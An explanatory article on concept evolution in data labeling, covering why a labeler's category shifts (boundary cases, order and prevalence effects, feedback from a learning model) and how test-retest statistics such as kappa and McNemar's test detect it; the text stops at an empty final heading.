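# Concept evolution and inconsistent labels in interactive labeling

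## What it means for a labeler's category to change

Labeling means attaching categories or ratings to items so that a computer program can learn from them. For example, a person marks an email "spam" or "not spam", or decides whether a web page is about travel. In supervised machine learning, an algorithm uses many labeled items to fit a model that reproduces the labels from the items, and the model then labels new items that no person has looked at. The model learns what counts as "spam" largely from the labels, so if they contradict each other, it is trained on the contradiction.

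The labeler assigns the labels, and the requester is the person or organisation that wants them and decides what they should mean. Someone who trains a filter for their own inbox is both, but in larger projects the roles belong to different people. *A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) describes how this might work in a product group. The requester, called the "problem owner", collects data, writes label guidelines (instructions that tell labelers how to apply the categories) and perhaps labels a few items personally. The owner then sends most of the data, say 50,000 examples, to outside labelers. On reviewing the returned labels, the owner may discover that the guidelines were wrong, in which case the process starts over. So the requester, too, may learn what the category should have been only by looking at labeled examples.

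A target concept is the category against which a labeler judges items, such as "cat" or "helpful answer". It is an idea in somebody's head, and guidelines capture only part of it because nobody can foresee every item. A boundary case is an item that the current definition of the category does not settle. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of "healthy food". A salad is easy to judge, but a salad under a creamy sauce forces the person to decide how to treat sauces, which they may never have considered.

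Labelers sometimes hand their labels to engineers and never see what becomes of them, but labeling can also be interactive. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difference with a story about biochemists who wanted a taxonomy of proteins. At first, machine-learning specialists would compute a grouping, meet the biochemists, hear that two particular proteins did not belong together, adjust the parameters, and come back for another meeting. Frustrated by this, the specialists developed algorithms meant to let people try many groupings in a single sitting. The paper calls this later style interactive machine learning and defines it by how the model updates. The updates are rapid (the model changes immediately after the person's input), focused (only a particular aspect of the model changes), and incremental (no single update changes the model very much).

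Their standard example is Crayons, a system that Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen presented in 2003 for separating an object in an image from its background. The user brushes over some pixels to mark them as foreground or background, and the system immediately shows how it would divide the whole image. The user then brushes again wherever the division is wrong, for instance along the edge of a hand.

In interactive labeling, a person works through examples, often while a model retrains, and can go back and revise earlier decisions. The person also keeps learning about the task. Amershi and colleagues describe music students training a system to turn gestures into sounds, some of whom adjusted their goals once they saw what it could do. The person and the system influence each other, which is awkward for any theory that treats the human simply as the source of correct answers.

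### From a fixed concept to a moving one

Much of machine learning has assumed, at least tacitly, that a labeler has the same idea of the category from the first item to the last, and that any label that departs from this idea is a mistake. Simard and colleagues write that traditional machine learning "assumes that the target concept is fixed and is defined by the labels". In active learning, a method in which the algorithm selects the items that a person should label next, that person is usually called an "oracle", a term that suggests someone who doesn't change their mind.

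Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, challenged this. They introduced the term concept evolution for "the changing nature of a person's underlying concept", where the underlying concept is the abstract notion of the class that the person is labeling for. Their point was that such change can produce inconsistent labels even though labeling looks like a simple task. (They also proposed a remedy, structured labeling, in which people sort items into named groups that they can rearrange later.)

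Suppose a requester asks a labeler to sort 500 photos into "cat" and "not cat". *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) explained the problem with the same task, and its awkward items included lions and a cat poster. The example below adds a cartoon cat.

Suppose a labeler is marking photos "cat" or "not cat". The first ones, such as a tabby on a sofa or a bicycle, are easy. Photo 40 shows a cartoon cat painted on a café window. The labeler hasn't thought about cartoons before, but marks it "cat" because anyone pointing at the window would call it a cat. Photo 95 is a lion. Lions belong to the cat family, so the labeler hesitates, then decides that someone who simply asks for cats probably means house cats, and marks it "not cat". This decision shifts the labeler's working idea of the category from something like "whatever people would call a cat" to something closer to "an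 actual house cat". Photo 160 shows a bedroom with a cat poster on the wall. Under the earlier idea, the labeler would have marked it "cat", but now notices that there is no animal in the room and marks it "not cat". Photo 310 is an exact duplicate of photo 40. The labeler has forgotten the first one and marks this one "not cat".

Two identical items now have opposite labels, even though the labeler looked carefully at the window both times and correctly applied the idea they held at that moment. The change of mind caused a problem only because the label on photo 40 stayed the same, as did the labels on any other drawings that came up before the lion. Simard and colleagues give a more ordinary example, in which someone labeling web pages about gardening counts the pages of botanical gardens as positive examples and later decides that they are negative. Every such page already labeled is now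 wrong by the person's own standard, and the paper calls finding and relabeling them all "a huge burden".

The later label is not necessarily better. The labeler in the example was guessing what the requester wanted, and if the requester is building a search tool for children's picture books, the cartoon was a cat and the first label was right. Amershi's short definition of concept evolution, "refining the target concept as data is observed", suggests progress, and people often do end up with a clearer idea than they began with. But the 2014 wording fits this example better because it describes a change without implying an improvement.

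Let c(x) be the label that the target concept gives to item x. In the older picture, the labeler answers c(x) but gives the wrong answer with some small probability ε. If ε is 5 per cent and the errors are independent, asking three times and taking the majority reduces the error to about 0.7 per cent. With concept evolution, the concept is c₁ before the lion and c₂ after it, and the two give different labels for the café window. The majority of three answers then depends on when the requester asks. It is "cat" if two of the questions come before the lion and "not cat" if two come after.

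The assumption that a labeler's concept is fixed persisted after the 2014 paper. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing methods for building image classifiers with a person in the loop typically assume the user starts with a static, well-understood concept. They had a reason to stress this gap because they were presenting a tool for people whose concepts are still forming, but Simard and colleagues had made much the same complaint in 2017.

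Little is at stake when a labeler's idea of "cat" changes, but content moderation systems learn from human judgments about much vaguer categories. So do language models trained on preference datasets, which are collections of judgments about which of several model outputs is better. If the labelers' idea of "unsafe" or "better" changes during the work, the model is fitted to a mix of standards that nobody chose, and the change may not be visible in the finished dataset.

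### Drift, slips, disagreement and another use of the term

Several other things produce data that looks much the same, and it is easy to mistake them for concept evolution.

Concept drift is a change in the world or the data over time. If the target concept is "the newest model of this phone", a photo that deserved the label last year no longer deserves it once a newer model comes out, although the photo and everyone's idea of "newest" are the same. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, give a broader, formal definition. They treat data as a stream in which each pair of an item X and a label y comes from a probability distribution p(X, y) that may vary with time. They call this distribution the concept, and drift has occurred when it differs between two points in the stream. If only the mix of items p(X)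 changes, for example because hairless cats become fashionable and appear in more photos, the change is usually called virtual drift. If the relation between items and labels p(y|X) changes, it is called real drift.

Taken literally, that definition also covers the café window, because the item stayed the same while its label changed, which is a change in p(y|X). A program that monitors only photos and labels therefore cannot distinguish a labeler's change of mind from a change in the world. The cause affects what to do next. Last year's label on the phone was correct when the labeler gave it, but a model for present use should rely on newer labels. The requester who asked about cats has been asking the same question throughout and needs a single label for the café window, possibly the older one.

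In an intermediate case, the requester openly rewrites the definition. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) calls this rule-induced concept shift. For example, a bank might flag transactions above 5,000 units and then lower the threshold to 3,000. The stored transactions stay the same, but the correct label changes for those between the two thresholds, and only for those. Similarly, only the boundary cases flipped for the cat labeler, and the tabby and the bicycle were never in doubt. But the bank can compute which records are affected because it has both versions of its rule in writing. The labeler wrote nothing down and may not have noticed any change, so nobody can list the affected photos.

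Random slips, such as pressing the wrong key or missing the cat behind the curtain, are the kind of error described in the older picture. The simplest way to tell them apart from concept evolution is to imagine showing the labeler the item again straight away. A labeler who had slipped would correct the label, while one whose concept changed only later would keep it. Slips can also affect any item, even an obvious one like the tabby, whereas concept evolution affects items near the boundary and tends to shift the labels of similar items in the same direction.

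Fatigue complicates this somewhat, because tired labelers make more mistakes, so their late labels differ from their early ones for reasons unrelated to the concept. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looks for one such pattern, which it calls "autopilot", using the length of a labeler's runs of identical labels. Requesters who suspect carelessness usually screen labelers or reject poor work. *Revolt*, a Microsoft Research paper on crowd labeling, warns that these measures do not help when the inconsistency comes from incomplete or ambiguous guidelines, and that they can lead to the rejection of honest work. The same should hold for the cat labeler, since more care would not have prevented the contradiction.

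Stable disagreement is a lasting difference between people, as when one labeler counts lions as cats, another doesn't, and both would say the same next month. Such differences often carry information. The sentiment paper just mentioned studies political writing in Setswana, where indirect phrasing can fall on the border between stating a fact and criticising someone. It treats the resulting split between "neutral" and "negative" labels as a property of the language rather than an error to remove. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the subject, traces disagreement to the data, the task or the labelers, and separates systematic variation, which a model can learn to represent, from random variation. In concept evolution, a single labeler comes to disagree with their own earlier judgments. Both kinds of disagreement can easily occur together in a large project. If two labelers both start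 out accepting cartoons and only one has come across the lion so far, they will differ over the café window this week and perhaps agree about it the next. A single comparison of their labels can't show whether the difference will last.

The last confusion is only about terminology, because researchers who study data streams were using "concept-evolution" before 2014 to mean the appearance of new classes in a stream. Masud, Chen and colleagues (2010) use it this way in *Addressing concept-evolution in concept-drifting data streams*. The usage is still current. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) defines concept evolution as the emergence of new labels and treats it as a separate problem from concept drift. In this sense, concept evolution happens when a classifier trained only on cats and dogs starts receiving photos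 of ferrets, and the remedy is to detect the new class and add "ferret" to the set of labels. This doesn't require anyone's idea of a cat to change. Kulesza and colleagues use the term for a change in what the labeler means by the labels, even though the labels themselves, such as "cat" and "not cat", can stay the same.

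## Why a labeler's category moves

The cat labeler's idea of a cat changed because a lion turned up and the labeler had to decide about lions. That is a fairly good reason to change a category, but experiments on human judgment have found others that are harder to defend. A label can also depend on the previous item, how common the category has recently been, how well the model in training is doing, and how the question was asked. Many of these experiments come from psychology and use colored dots or gambles instead of training data, so how much each cause matters in an ordinary labeling project is partly a guess.

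### Cases that the definition leaves open

A labeler who meets a boundary case has to choose a cutoff, which then becomes part of the category even if the labeler never states it.

Everybody knows what blue is, but few people have a rule for where it ends. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed online participants one dot at a time from a continuum of 100 colors between purple and blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. Without feedback, different people put the cutoff in different places. In another condition, the program told participants after each answer whether it was correct, using a line that the experimenters had drawn arbitrarily through the middle of the continuum, and the cutoffs moved close together. Feedback taught participants where the experimenters had put the line, but did not make them better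 at telling the colors apart.

As blue dots became rare in the feedback condition, participants grew stricter about calling a dot blue, and those who went on to the condition without feedback kept the new cutoff. A labeler's decision about the lion probably works in a similar way, except that the labeler decides alone and can't know whether the requester would agree. Experts have to make such decisions too, which may be part of the reason nine experts in a relabeling study by Kulesza and colleagues did not always repeat their own labels.

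The dots show that people differ in how they settle what the definition leaves open, and that they then tend to keep their choice. They don't show that a decision about one kind of item affects decisions about another, as happened with lions and cartoons. A more direct test would be to show lions to half of a group of labelers and then compare how the two halves label cartoons.

### The pull of the previous item

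A rating scale leaves even more to the labeler's judgment than a yes-or-no question does. If a requester asks for a score from 0 to 100 without explaining what 60 means, the labeler has to compare the item with something, and the easiest comparison is with the item they just scored.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for this influence in existing datasets that paid crowdworkers had labeled. They fitted the model

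Y(i,t) = β₀ + β₁·Y(i,t−1) + β₂·G(t) + η

where Y(i,t) is the score that labeler i gave to item t, Y(i,t−1) is the score the same labeler gave to the item before it, G(t) is an expert's judgment of item t, and η is random noise. If labelers judge every item on its own, the expert's judgment accounts for the scores and β₁ is zero. A positive β₁ means that scores tend to follow the previous score, and a negative one means that they tend to move away from it. For yes-or-no labels, Mathur and colleagues used the logistic version of the same model.

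They found effects in both directions. In one task, labelers read about two events and said which had happened first. Among labelers who matched the experts at least 60 per cent of the time, β₁ was −0.567. This means that if a labeler has a 50 per cent chance of giving a certain answer right after the opposite one, the chance falls to about 36 per cent right after that same answer. In another task, which asked whether one sentence followed from another, the comparable drop was only from 50 to about 46 per cent. Perhaps these labelers expected a fairly even mix of the two answers and grew suspicious of runs, which is a form of the gambler's fallacy. The drops may also have come from a contrast effect, in which a clear case makes the next one look weaker.

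The scores for machine translations showed the opposite effect. Labelers used a 100-point slider to rate how much of the meaning a translation had kept, and got no guidelines beyond three marks on the scale. A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a poor one. Mathur and colleagues suggest that the labelers started from their last score and adjusted too little.

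Averaging over fifteen labelers per translation still left a gap of 0.12, because all fifteen had seen the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues point out that somebody could exploit this by always placing a favored system's output just after a good translation. They suggest shuffling the items separately for each labeler. The pull then becomes independent noise, which averages out across labelers but remains in each individual label.

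The preceding item's effect on a label is mostly not concept evolution, because the labeler revises nothing and the same item would get its old label back if it came after a different one. But the translation ratings also show a slower change. Among the more reliable labelers, β₁ was 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch and 0.015 in the last third. Mathur and colleagues think that people were still calibrating their scale early on. If so, a 60 near the beginning of the batch and a 60 near the end come from slightly different scales, and changing the preceding item would not remove that difference.

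One rating doesn't always affect the next. When labelers rated news headlines for emotions such as anger and joy, Mathur and colleagues found no reliable effect among those whose ratings tracked the experts'. Each labeler gave a headline seven ratings, so six others came between one anger rating and the next, which may have been enough to remove the effect.

Labelers sometimes notice that earlier texts affect their scores. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes a project in which people scored texts for subjectivity and later rescored some of them. One labeler remarked that after several very subjective texts in a row, they felt more sensitive to objectivity and gave the next texts lower scores than they otherwise might have. This is one person's impression, but it matches the contrast effect. Each labeler saw the texts in a separate random order, as Mathur and colleagues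 advise, and the paper suggests that this may explain some of the disagreement between labelers. Shuffling therefore protects the average score from order effects but makes individual labelers look less consistent with one another.

A labeler's judgments may also change gradually over a batch. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analyzed labels from 908 people in the United States, who each judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The order within a batch was random, so the later tweets should have been about as hateful or offensive as the earlier ones. Yet the fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled "hate speech", and about 4.5 points less likely to be labeled "offensive".

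Beck and colleagues lean towards fatigue or boredom as the explanation, but admit that their data can't settle it. Everyone who labeled a given batch saw it in the same order, so it is hard to separate the effect of a tweet's position from the effect of the tweets around it. Another possibility is that the labelers got used to the material. They called well over half of the tweets offensive, probably a much higher share than most people meet in a day, and after thirty such tweets a mild insult may no longer stand out. This could happen without fatigue, and there is good experimental evidence that people's categories change with how common the examples are.

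### When the category becomes rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, reported seven experiments on how people's categories shift, most of them with colored dots. In the first, 21 Harvard students each saw 1,000 dots and pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue". For one group, half of the dots came from the blue side of the color continuum throughout. For the other group, the share was 50 per cent over the first 200 dots, fell in steps over the next 150, and stayed at 6 per cent from dot 351 to the end. The second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgments stayed the same. Levari and colleagues used the term prevalence-induced concept change for this tendency to widen a category as examples of it become rare.

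In a later replication, *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020) gave the dots task to 60 younger and 60 older adults. One dot was a third of the way from purple to blue. The share of younger adults who called it blue rose from 19 per cent early in the session to 73 per cent after blue dots had become rare. Among the older adults, it rose from 30 to 58 per cent.

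Levari and colleagues tried several ways of getting rid of the effect:

- They told participants beforehand that blue dots would become less common, and the category widened anyway.
- They asked participants to give a dot the same answer if they saw it again. The effect did not shrink, and in the fitted model it was actually somewhat larger than without the instruction.
- They combined the instruction with a $10 bonus for the five most consistent people in the study. This did weaken the effect, though a good deal of it remained. Ten dollars is a modest incentive, and only five people could win it.
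- They cut the share of blue dots from 50 to 6 per cent all at once, which made no difference compared with the gradual decline.

When blue dots became more common instead of rarer, participants narrowed the category. If the tweet labelers were getting used to offensive language, their category would probably narrow too.

Two of the experiments used material closer to real labeling work. In one, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening, and called more of the ambiguous faces a threat once the clearly threatening ones had become rare. In the other, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. At first a third of the proposals were clearly unethical (one would have had participants lick frozen human feces), and by the end only about 4 per cent were. One of the ambiguous proposals was to give people a plant that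 causes itching, tell them it relieves itching, and record their reactions. Students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals after most of the clearly unethical ones had disappeared. Online content moderators make fairly similar judgments, and the share of flagrant violations in their queue can fall in the same way, for example after an automatic filter starts to catch them.

The finding is well supported for dots. Besides the work by Devine and colleagues, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two more experiments in which changing how often blue appeared shifted the category. Results with more complex material are less consistent. In the ethics task, Devine and colleagues found a reliable effect only for younger adults. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), review work on body size in which people's category shifted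 for women's bodies but not for men's. They suspect that social expectations limit how far some categories can move.

Feedback matters more than any of these factors because it can reverse the effect. Radiologists and airport screeners are known to miss rare targets, which looks like the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found. Lyu and colleagues produced both patterns with the same dots by cutting the share of blue from 50 to 10 per cent. Participants called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they got no feedback, but the same participants called fewer of them blue when the program told them after each answer whether it was right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback can only notice that they have been saying "no" a lot, so they compensate by saying "yes" more often, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more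 careful about saying "yes".

*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) found much the same in a visual search for a letter T among Ls. When targets were rare, 106 participants who received feedback missed more of them, while another 98 without feedback showed no reliable change in misses but more often reported a T that wasn't there. In a large online study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next*, low prevalence with feedback made people more conservative, as usual, but the opposite shift without feedback, a widening of the category, was too weak to be statistically reliable.

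Most labelers never hear whether a particular label was right, often because nobody knows the right label yet. Without this feedback, these experiments suggest that a category will widen as its examples become rare. Some requesters plant test items with known answers and tell labelers when they get one wrong, which could narrow the category instead. Active learning can make positives rarer without anyone planning it, because the algorithm might select many likely positives at first and only a few later.

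### A new concept, or an echo of recent items?

The name "concept change" implies that people end up with a different idea of blue. Robert Wilson, a psychologist who later worked with Devine and colleagues, offered a more economical explanation in 2018. In Wilson's account, the widening is simply what the pull of previous items looks like when the mix of items changes. The model, as Devine and colleagues present it, gives the probability p of answering "blue" on trial t, and in terms of log-odds it comes to

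log[p/(1−p)] = β₀ + β_f·f + β_F·F + β_C·C

Here β₀ is the person's general bias toward one answer, and f is the color of the current dot. F is a weighted sum of the colors of earlier dots, and C is a weighted sum of the person's earlier answers. Both sums give more weight to recent trials.

Earlier dots and earlier answers influence a judgment in opposite directions. After a run of purple dots, an ambiguous dot looks bluer. But people also tend to repeat their recent answers, so a run of "not blue" makes another "not blue" more likely. When blue becomes rare, most recent dots are purple and most recent answers are "not blue". The dots have the stronger influence, so people call more of the ambiguous dots blue. Recent answers alone can't explain this increase, because their influence would reduce it.

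Wilson's strongest evidence is that both influences already affect people's judgments when the mix of colors is constant. Wilson could use measurements from that condition to predict how far judgments would shift once the mix changed. The older adults in the later study also fit this account in the dots task, where they repeated their own previous answers more than the younger adults did and their category widened less. The two age groups also behaved differently in the ethics task, but the model's estimates for them showed no notable difference, so something else must explain how their behavior differed there.

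According to range-frequency theory, a related explanation, people judge an item by where it lies within the range of items they have seen and by how it ranks among them. Albrecht and Spektor describe a supporting 2022 follow-up by Levari. When Levari extended the range of the rare category so that the ambiguous items kept their relative position, the category widened less or not at all.

The most direct way to tell a lasting change of concept from an echo of recent items is to bring the blue dots back. If the effect is an echo, people's old cutoff should return as soon as the run of purple has faded from the weighted sums. If they have revised their idea of blue, the wider category should persist for a while. Another test is to leave more time between items. The dots followed each other by less than a second, whereas the ethics proposals were about five seconds apart and produced the smallest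 effect in the original experiments, as Wilson pointed out. We would expect this from an echo, but proposals differ from dots in many other ways, so a fair comparison would vary only the delay. One could also show people the ambiguous items the next day, with nothing before them.

*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* asked people how similar colors looked, without asking them to categorize the colors. The mix of colors also changed these judgments. The shift therefore doesn't depend on a habit of pressing one key more than the other, which fits the part of Wilson's account that concerns past dots. The result doesn't show how long the change lasts, which Albrecht and Spektor regard as an open question.

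How a requester fixes inconsistent labels depends on why the category moved. If the cause was the temporary influence of recent items, the remedy is to shuffle the items and perhaps leave longer gaps between similar ones. If the change was lasting, the early and late labels follow different definitions, and somebody has to choose one and relabel the rest.

### Judging a learner that changes

Labelers react to the items, but in interactive labeling they also see what the model does with their labels, and this can change what they want it to do.

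The music students Amershi and colleagues describe used the Wekinator, a system that Rebecca Fiebrink, Perry Cook and Dan Trueman built for designing musical instruments. A user records pairs of gestures and sounds, such as an arm position and its note, and a neural network learns to fill in sounds for the positions in between. The user then plays the result and adds more examples. The students learned to recognize their own noisy examples and give clearer ones, and in some cases they also adjusted their goals. A professional cellist who was trying to train the system to recognize bow strokes discovered that their own strokes were less precise than they had thought.

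These are observations of a few people, without a comparison group, but they show that the learner's output can lead a person to revise quite different things. The cellist corrected a false belief about the examples. The students who adjusted their goals changed the target itself, and a model that satisfied them at the end might have disappointed them at the start. (People who grade the outputs of language models also revise their criteria as they go, a pattern known as criteria drift.)

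MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) studied how to train robots through praise and criticism. In a controlled experiment reported in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, they asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. After each step, participants rated the dog on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to +50 (generous reward). Everyone rated three walks. In the first two, the dog cut straight through the green squares, took a safe but roundabout route, or took the best route, depending on the participant's group. In the third, every dog took the roundabout route, so all participants rated the same first step.

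| Behavior on the first two walks | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (through the green) | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright (safe but roundabout) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (shortest safe route) | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants praised the step if the dog had been doing worse and criticized it otherwise, even though their written instructions gave them the same goal throughout. They seem to have been rating the dog's improvement, though a naive reader of the data would assume they were rating the step itself.

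MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this is a sensible way to teach, and describe it with a quantity called the advantage:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Q(s,a) is how well the learner will do if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual, and V(s) is how well it will do if it just carries on as usual. The advantage of the action is Q(s,a) − V(s). Suppose a dog can take a route through the green worth 2 points, a roundabout route worth 6, or the best route, worth 10. If the dog always walks through the green, switching to the roundabout route has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4. If it always takes the best route, the same switch has an advantage of 6 − 10 = −4. The roundabout route therefore deserves a reward early in training and a penalty later.

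The formula doesn't quite match the ratings people gave. A dog that had taken the roundabout route all along was neither improving nor getting worse, so its step had an advantage of zero, but participants gave it the lowest average rating, though the difference from the "good" group was not statistically reliable. Perhaps they were losing patience with a dog that never improved. The ratings depended on what the dog had done before, so an algorithm that treats them as fixed scores for each step will get contradictory data.

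People also use the rating scale for other purposes. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had users teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by rewarding and punishing its actions. Some users rewarded objects that the robot had not touched yet, such as an empty bowl, because they wanted it to pick them up next. In another study, a robot asked its teachers one question after another, and some of them said afterwards that they had lost track of what they were teaching. A labeler's category can change this way too, and an efficient active-learning system could easily cause it.

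### Answers that people construct when asked

The explanations so far assume that the labeler has some view of the item, which neighboring items or the learner's progress then shift. For some questions, the labeler may have no settled view to begin with.

The classic evidence is the preference reversal that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. They gave people pairs of gambles in which one offered a good chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a large one. As a made-up example, a 90 per cent chance of $10 and a 10 per cent chance of $90 are both worth $9 on average. When people chose between the two gambles, they often preferred the safer one. When they priced each gamble separately, many of the same people gave the riskier one the higher price. If they had a fixed ranking of the gambles, both methods should have revealed it.

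Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it, and that the form of the question affects the result. For example, people pricing a gamble pay more attention to the size of the prize, because both are sums of money, but they give more weight to the chance of winning when choosing between gambles.

Similar effects occur in labeling. In the study by Beck and colleagues, tweet labelers worked with several screen layouts. When the questions about offensive language and hate speech appeared on one screen, the labelers marked about 28 per cent of the tweets at the start of a batch as hate speech. The figure was about 35 per cent for the same tweets when labelers went through the whole batch for offensive language before going through it again for hate speech. It is hard to say which figure shows what the labelers really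 thought, and on Slovic's view there may be no answer.

Constructed judgments can still be stable. A labeler who gets the same question in the same layout every time may construct the same answer every time. Answers start to vary when something around the question changes, even if nobody meant to alter the category. For instance, a requester might redesign the screen halfway through a project.

### Better concepts and merely different ones

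Boundary cases are the most likely of these causes to improve a category, because they make the labeler decide a question that was open. But this helps only if the requester would have decided the same way, which was doubtful in the cat example. Watching the learner can also help, as it helped the cellist, but a person who lowers their goals to suit a weak model makes the task easier without necessarily getting closer to what they wanted.

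There is little reason to accept a shift caused by the previous item, since a translation does not get better because the one before it was good. Whether a category should widen when its examples become rare depends on the task. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas when yellow ones run out, but a police officer should not start to count jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. Likewise, widening is reasonable if a requester wants the worst 5 per cent of posts each week, but it distorts the labels if the requester wants every post that breaks a fixed rule. Ratings that reward improvement are informative if the requester knows that they do so, and misleading otherwise. If labelers form an answer only when asked, a different layout may prompt a more careful judgment or just a different one.

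You can rarely tell from the labels alone which of these has happened. Suppose the labeler gives each item a strength s, such as how catlike it looks, and answers "cat" when s is above a cutoff θ. The label for the café window changes from "cat" to "not cat" if s has fallen or θ has risen, but it shows only which of the two is larger. The same two contradictory labels could result if the labeler ruled out drawings after seeing the lion, if a perfect tabby in the photo just before made the cartoon look less catlike, if cats became so common in the later photos that the labeler grew choosier, or if the model kept failing on drawings until the labeler gave up on them.

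A larger set of labels makes it somewhat easier to tell why a label changed. If every drawing switches labels after photo 95 and nothing else does, the labeler probably made a ruling about drawings. An analysis like the one Mathur and colleagues ran can reveal whether labels depend on the neighboring photos, but only if someone recorded the order in which each labeler saw the items. A finished dataset often contains only the items and their labels, so it wouldn't even show that the lion came between the two café windows.

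## Measuring whether a labeler has changed

To find out whether a labeler's idea of a category has changed, requesters usually have the same person label the same items twice. The cat labeler did this by accident with the café window, but a single pair of contradictory labels could also be a mistake. With a few hundred pairs, a requester can estimate how often the labeler changes a label and whether the changes are mostly in one direction.

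### Two passes over the same items

Suppose a labeler marks 200 photos "yes" or "no" and marks them again some weeks later, without seeing the first answers. Each photo then falls into one of four groups.

| | Second time "yes" | Second time "no" |
|---|---|---|
| First time "yes" | 70 | 8 |
| First time "no" | 28 | 94 |

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that got the same label both times. Here it is (70 + 94)/200, or 82 per cent. When both sets of labels come from one person, this figure measures self-consistency. The same calculation with two people's labels gives the agreement between labelers.

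Some of that 82 per cent would occur by luck, because a labeler who says "no" to nearly everything will mostly repeat their own answers whatever the photos show. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two answers were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The labeler said "yes" to 39 per cent of the photos the first time and 49 per cent the second time. If the answers were unrelated, both would be "yes" in 0.39 × 0.49 = 19.1 per cent of cases and both "no" in 0.61 × 0.51 = 31.1 per cent, so pₑ is about 0.502 and kappa is about 0.64.

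The correction for chance matters most when one label is rare. If a labeler says "yes" to six of the 200 photos each time, but only two photos get a "yes" both times, agreement is 96 per cent and kappa is only about 0.31.

Neither measure takes much notice of direction, although 28 photos in the table went from "no" to "yes" and only 8 went the other way. McNemar's test looks only at these 36 photos. If b and c are the numbers of changes in the two directions, the statistic is

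χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = (8 − 28)²/36 ≈ 11.1

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a value as high as 11.1 would occur only about once in a thousand times, so this labeler has very probably become more inclined to say "yes".

A second labeler might also change 36 labels, but 18 in each direction. Agreement is again 82 per cent and kappa is almost the same (0.635, compared with 0.638), but McNemar's statistic is 0. The first labeler seems to have applied different standards to the early and late labels, while the second labeler's changes look like noise. A requester who looked only at agreement and kappa would miss this difference.

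Noise alone produces, on average, as many changes from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes". If the labeler says "yes" to photo i with the same probability pᵢ on both occasions, the probability of a "yes" followed by a "no" is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the probability of a "no" followed by a "yes" is (1 − pᵢ)pᵢ, which is equal. This holds for every photo, easy or hard, even if the labeler misses cats far more often than they see cats that aren't there. An imbalance too large to be due to chance therefore means that pᵢ has changed for at least some photos.

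Lopsided changes don't prove that the labeler has a new idea of a cat, because a tired labeler who overlooks more cats in the second session will also produce them. The test can also miss a real change of concept. If the labeler has stopped counting 18 cartoons as cats and started counting 18 lions, the changes cancel out and the statistic is 0. Looking at the 36 photos would make the change obvious.

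The choice of items to repeat matters too. A requester who rechecks only the photos first labeled "yes" will miss any that the labeler would now change from "no" to "yes", so the test can't reliably show how the labeler has changed.

Bowker's test extends McNemar's to more than two labels by comparing the traffic between each pair of labels:

χ² = Σ (nᵢⱼ − nⱼᵢ)²/(nᵢⱼ + nⱼᵢ), summed over all pairs i < j

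where nᵢⱼ is the number of items that went from label i to label j. With the labels "yes", "no" and "unsure" there are three pairs, and a labeler who has begun to resolve unsure cases as "yes" will produce a large term for that pair and small ones for the others.

### Nine experts, four weeks apart

Kulesza and colleagues supported the idea of concept evolution with five experiments. In one, which Amershi later summarized, nine machine-learning experts labeled the same 200 pages in two sessions four weeks apart. On average, an expert gave 81.7 per cent of the pages the same label both times, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points across experts. A chi-square test of symmetry, the family that includes McNemar's and Bowker's tests, showed a significant change for six of the nine.

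An average expert therefore changed about 37 labels. If there were two labels to choose from, McNemar's test would give a significant result only if those changes split 25 to 12 or more unevenly between the two directions. Nine people who were merely noisy would produce about 0.45 significant results on average (nine tests at 5 per cent each), so six is hard to explain by chance. The other three may have been noisy, or their labeling may have shifted too little, or too evenly in both directions, to be detected.

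Nine people is a small group, but an interesting one because they are machine-learning experts, who know how inconsistent labels affect a model. If they can't keep their definition of a category constant, there is little reason to expect people who have never trained a model to do so.

The study can't show that labeling caused the change. The sessions were four weeks apart, and some of the experts might have drawn the line differently in the second session even if they had labeled nothing in the first. To separate the effect of labeling from the effect of time, one could have half of the labelers label several hundred other pages during the interval and the other half label none. If labeling changes where people draw the line, the first half should shift more.

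### Search results that people judged twice

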